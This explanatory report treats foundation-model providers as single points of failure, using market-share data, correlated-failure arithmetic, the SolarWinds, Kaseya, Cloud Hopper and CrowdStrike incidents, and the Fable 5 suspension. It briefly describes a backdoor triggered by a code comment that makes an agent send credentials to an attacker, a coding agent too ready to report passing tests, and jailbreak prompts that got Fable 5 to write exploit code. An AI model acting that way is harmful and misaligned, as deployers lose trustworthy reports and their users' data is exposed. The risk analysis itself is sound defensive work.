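# Foundation Model Providers as Single Points of Failure for the Businesses That Build on Them

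## How many products come to depend on a few model providers

A foundation model is a large AI model that its developer trains on broad data and that other organisations adapt to many uses, such as answering customers, reviewing contracts or writing software. A provider trains such a model or hosts it for others. Downstream deployers are businesses whose products or internal systems run on someone else's model. A single point of failure is a component whose failure can bring down everything that relies on it. A handful of providers supply most of the models in commercial use, so a fault or break-in at one of them can affect many deployers at once, much as a compromised managed service provider (a firm that runs other organisations' IT systems) exposes all its clients.

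### From the developer to the end user

The chain begins with a developer, such as Anthropic, OpenAI or the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Training produces a file of weights, or parameters, which are the numbers the model uses to turn an input into an output. There are often hundreds of billions of them. A language model takes in text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and uses its weights to compute how probable each possible next token is. Anyone with the file and enough hardware can run the model, but reading the numbers line by line does not reveal how it will behave.

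A hosting firm then keeps the weights on its servers and runs them on request. Sometimes the host is the developer itself, and often it is a cloud company. Amazon and Google resell Anthropic's models, and *What enterprises can learn from Anthropic's IPO prospectus about vendor dependency* (McEachran, 2026) reports that 48% of Anthropic's revenue between January and September 2026 came through its cloud providers. Customers reach a hosted model through an API (application programming interface). Their software sends a request over the network and receives the model's output, and the weights never leave the host. Some customers add a router or gateway, which passes each request to one of several providers. Hosts, routers, gateways and the code libraries that connect to them make up the serving layer.

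A deployer can use the model as supplied or become a fine-tuner by training the model further on its own data. In supervised fine-tuning, the trainer collects examples of good output and adjusts the weights to make such output more probable. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks, a scoring rule grades the attempts, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more frequent. Both methods modify the supplied weights.

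An agent builder goes further and lets the model act. The model produces a tool call, a piece of output in an agreed format that names a command and its arguments. The agent builder's software executes the command and feeds the result back as new input. Cursor (2026), in its *Composer 2 Technical Report*, describes the run of a programming agent as a series of actions, each drawn from a probability distribution

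π_θ(a_i | x, a_1, y_1, …, a_{i−1}, y_{i−1}),

where x is the task, the a's are the agent's actions, the y's are the responses that earlier tool calls brought back, and θ stands for the weights. The same θ enters at every step. A flaw in the weights therefore has as many chances to show itself as the agent has actions, and some of those actions run shell commands or edit files.

### What a deployer can inspect, freeze or replace

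Deployers depend on a supplied model in three main ways, and these differ a good deal in how much control they leave.

| Form of dependence | What the deployer can inspect | What it can freeze | What it can replace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calling a hosted model | Inputs, outputs and the provider's documentation | A dated version, for as long as the provider serves it | The model, after reworking prompts and repeating tests |
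| Fine-tuning on the provider's servers | Inputs, outputs and its own training data; the new weights normally stay with the provider | The tuned version, for as long as the provider serves it | The model, after training another one on the saved data |
| Downloading open weights | Every weight, though seldom the original training data | A private copy, indefinitely | The host, at once; the model, after new tests and perhaps new training |

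A hosted model is the easiest kind to switch away from, but it is also the hardest to examine. Even when a deployer uses a dated version, the host can still change the hardware, the filters and the software around the weights without the deployer seeing it. Fine-tuning on the provider's servers makes switching harder, because the work put into tuning does not carry over to a competitor.

An open-weight model is one whose parameters anyone can download and run. Nobody can withdraw a deployer's copy or change it without the deployer's knowledge. But the developer can't repair that copy remotely, so if it discovers a fault, everyone who holds a copy has to hear about it and act. Many deployers rent open-weight models from hosting firms, in which case they can choose the host but lose most of the other advantages in the table's last row.

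### Composer 2 and Kimi K2.5

Cursor makes software in which AI agents write and edit code. In March 2026 it released its own model, Composer 2. According to The Decoder's *Cursor quietly built its new coding model* (2026), the company needed one because it competed with Anthropic and OpenAI while depending on their models. Users then noticed references to Kimi and pressed for an explanation, as eWeek reported in *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot's Kimi Tech* (2026). Cursor confirmed that it had started from Moonshot's open-weight Kimi K2.5, which meant it had added a Chinese supplier while trying to depend less on two American ones.

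According to the technical report, Cursor started with Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, which has 1.04 trillion parameters, 32 billion of them active for any one token. Cursor continued the pretraining on a mix of data dominated by code, added a short round of supervised fine-tuning, and then ran reinforcement learning on a large set of programming tasks in simulated Cursor sessions. Another company, Fireworks AI, ran the model during the reinforcement learning, so Cursor sent it updated weights after every training step. The finished agent can read and edit files, run shell commands and search the web. A bank whose programmers use the agent relies on Cursor by contract and also on Moonshot's weights, though it may not know this, and the bank's customers depend on both companies through the bank.

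Cursor's Lee Robinson, cited by eWeek, said the base accounted for roughly 25% of the total training compute. That figure shows how much training Cursor added, but it is a poor measure of how much of Kimi's behaviour remained. The later training clearly changed what the model could do, since the score on Cursor's own benchmark rose from 36.0 for Kimi K2.5 to 61.3 for Composer 2. That gain doesn't show whether the training would also have removed an unwanted trait. *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training* (Zhan, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) examines that question, and opens with Composer 2 as an example of developers controlling the later training but starting from another party's weights. When Cursor chose a base, it tested candidates on predicting its internal code, coding knowledge and state tracking. None of these accounts reports a fault in Kimi K2.5.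 Cursor, which has since taken the name Grok Build, built the successor, Composer 2.5, on the same checkpoint.

Businesses that deploy models often cannot say which ones they run. VentureBeat's *VB Pulse AI Infrastructure and Compute Report* (2026) describes a small survey of 102 people at or advising organisations with 100 or more employees. Of those who answered the question, 27% could not say with confidence which of their models were open-weight. Most of the organisations running open-weight models could not say whether any came from a Chinese laboratory. A firm that does not know its base model cannot tell whether a warning about that model applies to it.

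### How concentrated the market is

Economies of scale are a reason to expect few suppliers. Vipra and Korinek (2023), in *Market concentration implications of foundation models*, point out that training a leading model has a high fixed cost while serving one more customer costs very little, so a provider's average cost falls as it grows. They saw a tendency towards natural monopoly.

The figures for 2026 fit an oligopoly better. The broadest estimate is in *2026: The State of Enterprise AI* (2026), by the venture capital firm Menlo Ventures. Menlo combines a survey with modelled estimates, and it invests in Anthropic, as THE Journal noted in *Enterprise AI Spending Outpaces Adoption Growth, Report Finds* (2026). *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1* (Kharazian, 2026) uses actual payments by American customers of Ramp, a company that handles business spending. Marshall's VentureBeat article,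 *69% of enterprises that install OpenAI's agent platform make it primary* (2026), records which agent platform each of 162 enterprises treats as its main one. *Leaders, gainers and unexpected winners in the Enterprise AI arms race* (Wang, Kahl and Xu, 2026) reports a survey of 100 senior executives at large companies, conducted by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, which holds a stake in OpenAI.

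| Source and date | Measure | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Menlo Ventures, September 2026 | Share of enterprise spending on model APIs | 55% | 31% | 9% |
| Kharazian, October 2026 | Share of Ramp's businesses that pay the company | 44.8% | 40.6% | – |
| Marshall, August 2026 | Share naming its agent platform as primary | 11% | 33% | 24% |
| Wang and colleagues, January 2026 | Share using its models in production | 44% | 78% | – |

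Different measures put different providers first, but nearly the same few companies appear in all of them. Menlo estimates that three companies receive 95% of API spending. Spending shares mostly reflect heavy users, however, as Kharazian finds that 1% of businesses account for 80% of the revenue that OpenAI and Anthropic receive. The number of paying businesses is a better guide to how many firms one provider's failure would affect, though it is also imperfect. Benaich (2026) notes in *AI adoption in 2026* that Ramp's index covers more than 85,000 American businesses but misses free tools and payments made outside Ramp, and that a payment does not prove active use. The index also misses firms that buy applications built on these models from other vendors.

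Open-weight models reduce dependence on a few providers less than their number suggests. Menlo puts them at 19% of enterprise usage but only 4% of spending, because their prices are low. *美国企业开源模型账单，89%付给中国AI* (2026), from the Chinese news site 观察者网 (Guancha), cites the same Menlo report as finding that Moonshot's Kimi alone receives 61% of what American enterprises spend on open models. Menlo also found that 10% of AI developers train supplied models further, as Composer 2's developer did, up from 6% a year before. Of those, 91% rely on an outside partner to do it, which adds another company to the chain they depend on.

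Many firms use more than one supplier. The opinion piece *Rent the model. Own the harness. Own the network* (Messer, 2026) charts an often-repeated figure that 81% of enterprises run three or more model families, up from 68%. The figure matches the survey by Wang and colleagues, but the survey counts models "in testing or production", which is a weaker claim than running them. Its respondents were all large firms already deploying AI, and the survey company did not choose them at random. Ramp's payment data give a firmer lower bound. In October, 56.8% of its businesses paid for some AI product, so the share paying both Anthropic and OpenAI must be at least 44.8 + 40.6 − 56.8 = 28.6%, or half of the paying firms. The same calculation with the January figures in Ramp's *Anthropic's breakout month* (2026) gives a lower bound of only 8.6%.

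A company that pays two providers cannot necessarily do without one of them. Wang and colleagues attribute the 81% to firms favouring different providers for different uses, such as Anthropic for software development and OpenAI for customer support. A company with that arrangement still depends on one provider for each product. It is also unclear how independently different models fail.

### The same average, a different worst year

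Concentration would matter even if large providers were no more likely to fail than small ones. If 1,000 deployers each have a 1% chance of a serious failure in any year, then on average 10 will fail per year, whether or not the failures share a cause.

If the failures are independent, the yearly count usually stays close to that average. It follows a binomial distribution with a standard deviation of √(1,000 × 0.01 × 0.99), or about 3.1. In about 96 years out of 100, there will be between 4 and 16 failures. The chance that all 1,000 fail in the same year is 0.01¹⁰⁰⁰, which is effectively zero.

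Now give all 1,000 the same cause of failure, for instance one provider. In 99 years out of 100 nothing happens, and in the remaining year everybody fails. The average is still 10. Reliability engineers call this a common-cause failure. In between lie the realistic cases, for which the variance of the yearly count is

n p (1 − p) [1 + (n − 1) ρ],

with n deployers, a yearly risk p, and a correlation ρ between the failures of any two of them. With 1,000 deployers, a correlation of only 0.01 makes the variance about 11 times as large.

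A good track record gives little reassurance about the risk from a shared provider. Suppose 1,000 deployers each have a 1% chance of failing in a given year, with a tenth of that risk coming from the shared provider and the rest from their own mistakes. A normal year then has about nine failures, much as it would if all the risks were independent, but there is a one in a thousand chance each year that all 1,000 fail together. Ten years of incident statistics would almost certainly not include such a year.

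A single deployer also has little reason to avoid the popular provider, since its own risk is 1% either way. The difference matters to anyone who deals with many deployers at once. An insurer covering all 1,000 could manage with reserves for perhaps 20 claims a year if their failures were independent, but would need reserves for 1,000 if they all shared a provider.

A large provider may well be safer because it has more money for security. Vipra and Korinek raise a similar possibility, that a dominant producer under less competitive pressure to release quickly might take safety risks more fully into account. If the shared provider halves every firm's annual risk to 0.5%, the expected result over 200 years is a single year with 1,000 failures, compared with 2,000 scattered failures in the independent case. Even with fewer failures, the shared provider may still be worse if recovery depends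 on having unaffected firms to turn to.

### Four kinds of upstream failure

The blast radius of a failure, meaning the set of systems, data and people it can harm, depends on which link in the chain fails. The example leaves this out by treating failure as a single event.

The most obvious case is lost access. When a provider's servers go down, or the provider retires a model or cuts off a customer, every product that relies on that access stops working, and deployers notice within minutes. Fine-tuned versions on the provider's servers also become unavailable, but a downloaded copy keeps running.

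Attacks on the serving layer do not change the model's weights, but an attacker who controls a host, a gateway or a widely used client library may be able to read what customers send, steal their access keys or alter the model's answers, including tool calls that an agent will then carry out. A business that holds its own copy of the weights is only partly protected, because the software that runs them usually comes from elsewhere too.

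Backdoored weights are a fault in the model itself. A backdoor is hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. In experiments by Zhan and colleagues, the trigger is a short comment in a code file, and an agent that reads it may send a file of credentials to the attacker. Everyone who downloads the model also gets the backdoor, so all deployers share the flaw from the first day. They won't necessarily fail at the same time, because the attacker can choose where and when to place the trigger.

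A model can be misaligned, meaning that it tends to act against what its developers or users intend, without any attacker or trigger. A subtle case might be a coding agent that is slightly too ready to report that a test passed. Provider updates, fine-tuning and distillation (training one model on another's outputs) can all spread such a tendency. Each deployer sees a few odd results and has no obvious reason to suspect that many others are seeing them too.

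## What the Cloud Hopper, SolarWinds and Kaseya compromises showed

Several mass failures began at suppliers of ordinary business software and IT services, and investigators have documented some of them in detail. In Cloud Hopper, SolarWinds and Kaseya, an attacker reached many organisations through one supplier. In the CrowdStrike outage of July 2024, the supplier's own mistake, not an attack, crashed its customers' machines. The time before anyone noticed ranged from under 80 minutes to about three years.

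### Cloud Hopper: access that service providers already had

Managed service providers need administrator rights to run their clients' computers, and the Cloud Hopper campaign exploited those rights. *Two Chinese Hackers Associated With The Ministry Of State Security Charged*, a December 2018 press release from the U.S. Department of Justice, describes the alleged steps. Prosecutors alleged that the two defendants belonged to a hacking group known as APT10 and worked with China's Ministry of State Security.

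From about 2014 the group broke into service providers and installed malware in files that imitated parts of the operating system, so that antivirus programs would overlook it. The malware let the group watch the machines and steal administrators' credentials. The group used those credentials to log in to other computers at the provider and then on the clients' networks, including ones that its malware had not yet infected. It packed the data it wanted into encrypted archives and moved these through other compromised machines, some on the networks of the provider's other clients, before sending them out.

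The victims were in at least 12 countries. Through one provider with offices in New York, the group reached clients in fields as different as banking, biotechnology and mining. The press release also mentions more than 45 technology companies, but those were victims of a separate campaign that began in 2006.

According to Security Affairs, PwC UK and BAE Systems uncovered Cloud Hopper in April 2017, about three years after it allegedly began. APT10 continued its intrusions after this exposure and into 2018, according to the indictment. Judging from the steps above, narrower access would have limited the damage most. For instance, providers could have used separate credentials for each client that worked only on the machines they had to manage. Scanning for malware would have helped less, because a login with a real administrator's password looks like maintenance.

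### SolarWinds: a signed update with a backdoor

SolarWinds, a company in Texas, makes Orion, a program that monitors networks and manages the devices on them. Russia's Foreign Intelligence Service entered the company's own network as early as January 2019, according to *Cybersecurity* (2022), a report by GAO, the US Congress's audit agency. SolarWinds' *An Investigative Update of the Cyberattack* does not establish how the attackers got in, but lists a flaw in another company's product, password guessing and phishing as the most likely ways.

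In October 2019 the intruders tested whether they could insert code into Orion. They then inserted a backdoor, SUNBURST, into versions that SolarWinds released between March and June 2020. A tool named SUNSPOT added the backdoor during the build, the automated process that turns source code into a finished program. The intruders left the stored source code unchanged, so a programmer reviewing it would have found nothing wrong.

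SolarWinds then signed the finished files and posted them on its update site. A digital signature shows that the holder of a particular key signed a file and that the file has not changed since. SolarWinds' signature was genuine, and the administrators who installed the update were following the usual security advice.

FireEye's *Highly Evasive Attacker Leverages SolarWinds Supply Chain to Compromise Multiple Global Victims* (2020) describes how the SUNBURST backdoor, once installed, waited 12 to 14 days, checked that the computer belonged to an organisation's network, and looked for security tools. It then looked up an internet address that contained an encoded form of the organisation's domain name, so the attackers could identify who had installed it. Some replies made SUNBURST shut down permanently. Others directed it to a server through which the attackers could copy files and start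 programs, in traffic that imitated that of SolarWinds' Orion software.

Far more organisations downloaded the backdoor than were hacked through it. Paganini (2020), in *SolarWinds confirms 18,000 customers may have been impacted*, quotes a filing in which SolarWinds told the US securities regulator that it had written to about 33,000 Orion customers and believed fewer than 18,000 might have installed an affected version. The company later explained that 18,000 was the number of downloads. Some of those customers never installed the file, and others ran it on servers without internet access, where it could not contact the attackers. From a sample of address lookups, SolarWinds estimated that the attackers had hacked fewer than 100 customers. The company had an interest in a low number, but The Washington Times (2021) gave a similar total of nine federal agencies and 100 companies. On either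 count, the attackers pursued about 0.6% of those who downloaded the update.

FireEye, a security company and SolarWinds customer, discovered the SolarWinds compromise. In *Prepared Statement of Kevin Mandia, CEO of FireEye, Inc*, Mandia (2021) told Congress that in late November 2020 the company received an alert that an employee's account had registered a second phone for login codes, which the employee had not done. More than 100 staff worked on the investigation. After running out of other leads, they decompiled SolarWinds' Orion software, turning the finished program back into code a specialist can read, and found the implant. FireEye told SolarWinds on 12 December and published the signs of infection the next day.

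By then, about eight and a half months had passed since SolarWinds signed the backdoored file that FireEye analysed, and nearly two years since the intruders entered SolarWinds. Urgent Communications' *SolarWinds attackers lurked for ‘several months’ in FireEye’s network* reports that they had also spent "several months" inside FireEye, though only for a few hours at a time. Another customer, the security company Palo Alto Networks, says its software blocked the attackers' next step on one of its Orion servers. But no one, including the US government, had exposed the campaign before FireEye did.

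Several things limited the harm. The most important was probably the attackers' restraint, which defenders could not control. Servers that could not reach the internet were safe from SUNBURST even with the backdoor installed. FireEye, Microsoft and the domain company GoDaddy also activated a kill switch. GAO's *SolarWinds Cyberattack Demands Significant Federal and Private-Sector Response* (2021) reports that Microsoft and its partners redirected traffic away from the attackers' domain. That stopped SUNBURST but did not remove intruders who had already moved deeper into a network. Federal agencies shared information slowly and had kept uneven records, which limited the evidence they could collect. GAO thought a recent executive order could improve both information sharing and record-keeping.

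### Kaseya: ransomware through the management software

Kaseya sells VSA, a program that service providers use to manage their clients' computers remotely. Kaseya (2021) said it had more than 35,000 customers, which managed computers for 800,000 to 1,000,000 businesses. Many of those businesses were dental practices, accounting firms and restaurants with fewer than 30 employees.

On 2 July 2021, attackers using the REvil ransomware exploited unknown flaws in Kaseya VSA servers that customers ran on their own premises. According to Kaseya's incident report, quoted by TechTarget, the attackers bypassed the login and used VSA's normal functions to install ransomware on the managed computers. Kaseya found no evidence that they had altered VSA's code, so comparing a customer's copy with a clean one would have revealed nothing.

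Ransomware attackers have to reveal their attack to demand payment. Kaseya received warnings from inside and outside the company at about 2 p.m., and within an hour it shut down the version of VSA that it hosted. It could not switch off the servers on customers' premises, so it used email, phone calls and notices in the product to ask their owners to do so. Speed mattered because the attackers began by cutting off administrators' access to VSA.

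Kaseya's *Important Notice August 4th, 2021* (2021) put the number of breached direct customers at fewer than 40 on the first evening and fewer than 60 three days later, with fewer than 1,500 businesses affected downstream. Outside experts suspected that the downstream figure was too low, according to The Star's *Number of victims in major ransomware attack still unclear* (2021). If both upper limits are right, the attack spread from each breached customer to about 25 businesses on average. These figures also don't show how many machines were affected at each business. Dark Reading's *Kaseya Releases Security Patch as Companies Continue to Recover* reports about 600 encrypted systems at Virginia Tech, which used VSA only for itself, and 1,500 to 2,000 probably affected at the Dutch firm Hoppenbrouwers Techniek.

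An earlier fix might have prevented the Kaseya attack. Researchers at DIVD, a Dutch group that looks for software flaws and warns those affected, had already found severe vulnerabilities in Kaseya's VSA software and reported them to the company. According to Trend Micro, the two were still preparing a coordinated disclosure when the attack came. DIVD's *Kaseya Case Update* (2021) describes how, during the attack, the researchers sent lists of exposed servers to network operators and national response teams, and saw the number online fall sharply. On 3 July Kaseya learned of only one new compromise, at a customer that had left its server on.

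Recovery took much longer than containment. Kaseya released a patch on 11 July and fully restored its hosted service early on 12 July. On 21 July it obtained a working decryption key from a third party it did not name, and said it had paid no ransom. *Kaseya Ransomware Attack*, guidance for providers and their customers from the US cybersecurity agency CISA, repeats Kaseya's statement that it had no evidence of a breach at any hosted customer. Those customers still went more than nine days without the product.

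### CrowdStrike: a faulty file and no attacker

CrowdStrike's Falcon is a security program that customers install on their computers. Its Windows version works partly inside the kernel, the core of the operating system. This lets it block malware early, but a fault there can crash the whole machine.

The failure on 19 July 2024 came from a mismatch that had been present since February. According to CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024), one kind of detection rule had 21 fields, but the sensor supplied only 20 values to compare with them. Four earlier releases of such rules had caused no trouble because the last field was always a wildcard, which matches anything, so the sensor never looked for the missing value. A new rule required a specific value in that field. The sensor read past the end of its list, into memory it should not have touched, and Windows crashed.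 CrowdStrike's automatic check had passed the file because the check assumed the sensor would supply 21 values.

CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024) says the file was released at 04:09 UTC and withdrawn at 05:27, 78 minutes later. Only Windows machines that were online then and received the file were at risk, but they numbered in the millions, according to The Hacker News (2024). Cybersecurity Help's *CrowdStrike publishes final root cause analysis of Falcon Sensor outages* lists airlines, banking and healthcare among the services affected. Withdrawing the file did not fix computers that had already crashed, and about 99% of sensors were back online only by 29 July.

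Many customers had reason to think they were protected against a bad update. CrowdStrike let them stay one or two versions behind on the sensor, and it released new sensors in stages, beginning with its own staff. Neither precaution applied to the detection rules, which went out separately and much faster. A customer on an older sensor could still receive the faulty file if the sensor was version 7.11 or later. CrowdStrike has since introduced staged releases for the rules and given customers some control over when they arrive. A staged release would very probably have confined this fault to a small group of machines, because the fault appeared so quickly.

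Hans de Vries of the EU's cybersecurity agency, quoted by SC Media UK, called the outage "an interesting lesson for the bad guys", because a single mechanism had set off the whole event.

### What the cases have in common

| Case | Within reach of the failure | Harmed | Time until discovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud Hopper | Clients of the breached service providers | Companies in at least 12 countries | About three years |
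| SolarWinds | Up to 18,000 customers | Fewer than 100, by SolarWinds' estimate | About eight and a half months after signing |
| Kaseya | At most about 1,000,000 businesses | 800 to 1,500, by Kaseya's estimate | The same day |
| CrowdStrike | Windows machines online during 78 minutes | Millions of machines | Under 78 minutes |

All four suppliers had privileged access to their customers' systems, either directly or through the software they sold. Customers had good reason to grant it, because managing a computer remotely or defending its kernel requires extensive rights. But anyone who controlled a supplier's systems could use the same rights, and a mistake by the supplier could affect customers' systems in the same way.

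Trusting the supplier's updates harmed customers in SolarWinds and CrowdStrike, and those who were slow to update fared better. But delay is not safer in general. Kaseya's customers were vulnerable because a patch had not reached them yet, and waiting two weeks to install it would have left them exposed for two weeks more. A two-week wait would not have revealed SUNBURST either, because it stayed dormant for about that long and then avoided most of its hosts.

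Selective activation explains much of the difference in discovery times. Suppose each organisation under active attack has a 0.1% chance of noticing in any month, independently of the others. With 100 active victims, the chance that at least one notices in a given month is

1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰ ≈ 9.5%,

so the attacker can expect to stay hidden for about ten and a half months. If the attacker goes after all 18,000 instead, somebody will almost certainly notice in the first month. The numbers are invented, but they show why a spy with access to thousands of networks might use very few of them. They also show why a small number of known victims says little about how many customers are exposed.

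Most customers learned of their exposure from somebody else. Mandia said that victims of the SolarWinds campaign did not know until law enforcement or a business partner told them. SolarWinds had a list of customers it could notify, but a dentist whose IT contractor used Kaseya's VSA may never have heard of Kaseya.

### How far the comparison with AI holds

The comparison fits agents best. A model that only returns text through an API has no permissions on the deployer's computers. An agent builder grants them by connecting the model to a shell or an email account, and a bad tool call then runs with whatever permissions the agent has. The deployer chooses what to connect, so it has more control than Kaseya's downstream businesses had. Hosting firms also resemble managed service providers in that they handle data from many clients in one place, and thieves targeted AI hosting firms in 2026.

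A deployer that fixes a dated version of a hosted model is much like a CrowdStrike customer who delayed sensor updates but still received updates through the company's other channel. The host's changes to the software around the model still reach the deployer, possibly at the same time as every other deployer.

A compromised model would be harder to inspect and repair than Orion was. Once FireEye suspected Orion, specialists could take the program apart, find the malicious code and publish a way to recognise it, all within about three weeks of the first alert. SolarWinds could then ship a version without that code. Further training may shift billions of a model's weights slightly, and subtracting one version from another shows which numbers changed but not how the model's behaviour changed. There is usually no separate block of weights to delete, either. A deployer can compare how two versions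 respond to test inputs, but this only finds behaviour that the tests provoke.

Hardly anybody decompiles the software updates they install, and SUNBURST sat in readable form on thousands of servers for months. But once someone suspects a problem in code, that suspicion can lead to proof fairly quickly. With a model, a deployer might have strong suspicions and still be unable to show other deployers what is wrong or confirm that a new version is clean.

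SolarWinds' main technical remedy doesn't transfer well to model training either. The company now builds its software in three separate environments, each with its own credentials, and compares the results, so an attacker would have to corrupt all three in the same way. This works because the same source code can be made to produce the same program each time, but two training runs on the same data usually end with different weights, and repeating the training of a large model is expensive. Even identical results would not reveal poisoned training data, since every run would learn from it.

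The signature on the backdoored Orion update correctly identified SolarWinds as the source, but it did not show that the update was safe. A signature on a model has the same limit. It proves who released the model and can show that a host has not swapped the file, but it does not prove how the model behaves.

The kill switch worked because every copy of SUNBURST had to look up an address in a domain that the defenders could take over. A backdoored model can be triggered without contacting an outside server, and an agent can send data out through tools that its owner has authorised. Disconnecting the system from the internet would block that route for stolen data, as it did for isolated Orion servers, but a coding model could still write a security hole into a program that someone later puts online.

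Staged releases should work about as well for AI models as for other software, catching faults that appear quickly. If a new model version produces broken tool calls, the problem will probably show up among the first 1% of users. But a backdoor would pass through every stage if no user supplied its trigger during the rollout, just as SUNBURST would have passed a trial shorter than its dormant period.

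A hosted model is in one important way easier to contain than any of these products, because all requests go to servers that the host controls. The host can withdraw a faulty version for everyone within minutes, without waiting for customers to act. Kaseya could do this for its hosted service but not for the servers on customers' premises, where all the known breaches occurred. The developer of an open-weight model can't withdraw copies that others have downloaded, and may not know who has them.

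Rolling back a hosted model also leaves no crashed computers to repair, although it cannot recall emails or remove code that an agent has already sent or written. Withdrawing the model stops every product that has no substitute model ready, including products the fault did not affect.

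## When a provider goes offline or withdraws a model

A deployer can lose a model because the provider's servers fail, a government orders the provider to stop offering it, the provider retires it, or the provider drops the deployer as a customer. These cases differ in how much warning the deployer gets and which substitutes it can still use.

### What stops working

Live requests fail first. When a customer types a question into a support chat, the deployer's software passes it on and gets back an error code. The gateway service LLM Gateway withdrew Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5 over what it called a usage-policy matter with the provider. Requests for the model then returned the code 410, which means it was no longer available. The gateway had offered Fable 5 both from Anthropic and through Amazon's cloud, and it closed both routes at the same time.

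Partial outages are less clear-cut. Anthropic's *Elevated errors for some models* (2026) describes a July evening when some requests failed, mainly those to Fable 5. Success rates recovered, the errors returned, and about two hours later Anthropic declared the problem solved. Retrying failed requests can keep software working through a short fault, but a client that retries three times may send four times its usual traffic to servers that are already having problems.

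Long agent tasks are more likely to run into an outage than single requests are. Uptime Institute (2026) cites Anthropic's own figure of about 99.05% availability for the Claude API over the 90 days to late April 2026, or roughly 20 hours of disruption. Suppose those hours came as 20 separate one-hour outages. A request lasting a few seconds would have had about a 0.9% chance of landing in one. An eight-hour task is interrupted if it starts during an outage or in the eight hours before one, so its chance would have been

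20 × (8 + 1) / (90 × 24) ≈ 8.3%.

An interrupted agent also leaves work half done. If the model stops responding after the agent has emailed 200 of 500 customers, restarting from the beginning would send 200 duplicates. The agent builder needs its own record of which steps are complete.

Handing an unfinished task to a different model is difficult because the new model may not be able to use the first one's reasoning. Some models return blocks of reasoning that the agent's software sends back with each later request, so that the model can pick up where it left off. According to the cloud vendor CloudPe, Anthropic's Opus models cannot read the blocks that Fable 5.1 produces, so a router that switches between them loses that part of the context. OpenRouter, which runs such a router, warns that even Fable 5.1 can reject its own reasoning if the deployer has since edited the earlier conversation,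 for instance to shorten it. Anthropic restricts the transfer of sessions from stronger to weaker models to stop rivals from training their own models on its output, which also makes it harder for its customers to fall back on another model.

Prompts and settings may not carry over either. According to Anthropic's *Model deprecations*, the API version of 21 October 2026 no longer accepts three settings that control how random the output is, including "temperature", and returns an error if a request includes one. Deployers can see that error, but a new model may also interpret an old prompt slightly differently and return plausible answers in the wrong format, which tests built around the old model's behavior may not catch.

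### The Fable 5 and Mythos 5 suspension

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released its strongest model in two forms: Fable 5, which had strict safeguards and was open to everyone, and Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards and went to selected partners for defensive security work. Three days later, the company received a US export control directive that barred foreign nationals from using either one, including those living in the United States and those on Anthropic's own staff. *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (Bloomberg Government, 2026) reports that a US official confirmed the Commerce Department sent the directive.

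Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it disabled Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 for all customers. Its other models, including Opus 4.8, stayed available. In *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, the law firm Greenberg Traurig calls the case the first known use of US export controls against a particular frontier model.

The fullest account of the government's grounds comes from Anthropic, which was a party to the dispute. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) complains that the letter cited national security without giving specifics. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) later explained that the government had learned of a report by Amazon researchers, who had found prompts that got past Fable 5's safeguards. Given these prompts, the model identified several software vulnerabilities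 and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them.

Anthropic objected that eight other models it tested, some of them much weaker, could all produce the same exploit demonstration. It also argued that no provider can rule out narrow jailbreaks (tricks that unlock one particular behaviour), and that recalling a model over each one would halt nearly all new releases. The company accepted that a government should be able to block unsafe models, but wanted a transparent process set out in law.

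In *Who pulls the plug* (2026), the British law firm Mishcon de Reya found this argument awkward coming from Anthropic, which had stressed how dangerous the model was. The two positions are compatible, since a dangerous model can have a loophole that exposes only ordinary abilities. The firm also noted that Anthropic was already in a dispute with the administration, in which a federal judge had found that earlier government measures seemed designed to punish the company. Customers lost access to the models that evening regardless of which side was right.

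Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* (2026) reports that more than a hundred executives, from companies including Adobe, Zoom and Google, asked the administration to lift the ban. They wrote that it had "taken the best models away from defenders". Camille Stewart Gloster, a former White House cyber official, said companies had been using Mythos to find vulnerabilities and test their defences. She added that a ban on foreign nationals could split security teams, which often include them.

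These are complaints rather than measurements, and the damage to finished products was probably small. Fable 5 had been on sale for only three days, so few deployers can have rebuilt anything around it. The same order against a year-old model would have broken far more. The most exposed firms were those whose software automatically adopts the newest model, a group Greenberg Traurig singled out.

Access returned in stages:

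| Date (2026) | What changed |
|---|---|
| 26 June | The government approved Mythos 5 for a set of US organisations |
| 30 June | It lifted the export controls on both models |
| 1 July | Fable 5 returned worldwide on Anthropic's own platforms, with the Amazon, Google and Microsoft clouds to follow "as quickly as possible" |
| 7 July | Last day on which Pro, Max, Team and some Enterprise plans included Fable 5, for up to half of the weekly usage limit; after that it required usage credits |

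Fable 5 was therefore unavailable for about 18 days, and it came back slightly changed. According to Anthropic, a new filter blocks the technique from the Amazon report in over 99% of cases, notifies the user, and sends the request to Opus 4.8. It also blocks harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging. A deployer that had tested its coding product on 11 June needed to test it again in July. Anthropic also promised to give the government earlier access to powerful new models and their safeguards, and to report significant jailbreaks quickly.

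### How often AI services fail

Ordinary outages are much more common than government orders. Ookla, which runs the outage-reporting site Downdetector, analysed 471 days of US data from 1 January 2025 to 16 April 2026, with 3.72 million user reports about four AI services and two clouds. Advanced Television's *AI risk surface has shifted* (2026) gives the results. Ookla counted a day as a severe disruption for a service if

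reports that day > 10 × the service's median daily reports over the whole period.

ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Microsoft Copilot together had 6 such days in the first quarter of 2025, 16 in the fourth, and 51 in the first quarter of 2026. Claude accounted for 39 of the 51, Gemini for 7, Copilot for 3 and ChatGPT for 2. Claude passed the threshold on 43% of the days in that quarter.

Part of that rise comes from how it is measured. Claude had almost no reports for about the first 195 of the 471 days, until mid-July 2025. The median is the 236th lowest day, so if all the early days rank below the later ones, it falls among the quietest 15% of days after Claude became popular. Reports can exceed ten times such a low median just because the service gains users, even if each user has no more trouble than before.

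ChatGPT users file many reports on a normal day, so an outage must be very large to count as severe. ChatGPT had only two severe days in early 2026, but it had four of the five largest AI disruptions in the data, including one with about 68,000 reports in December 2025.

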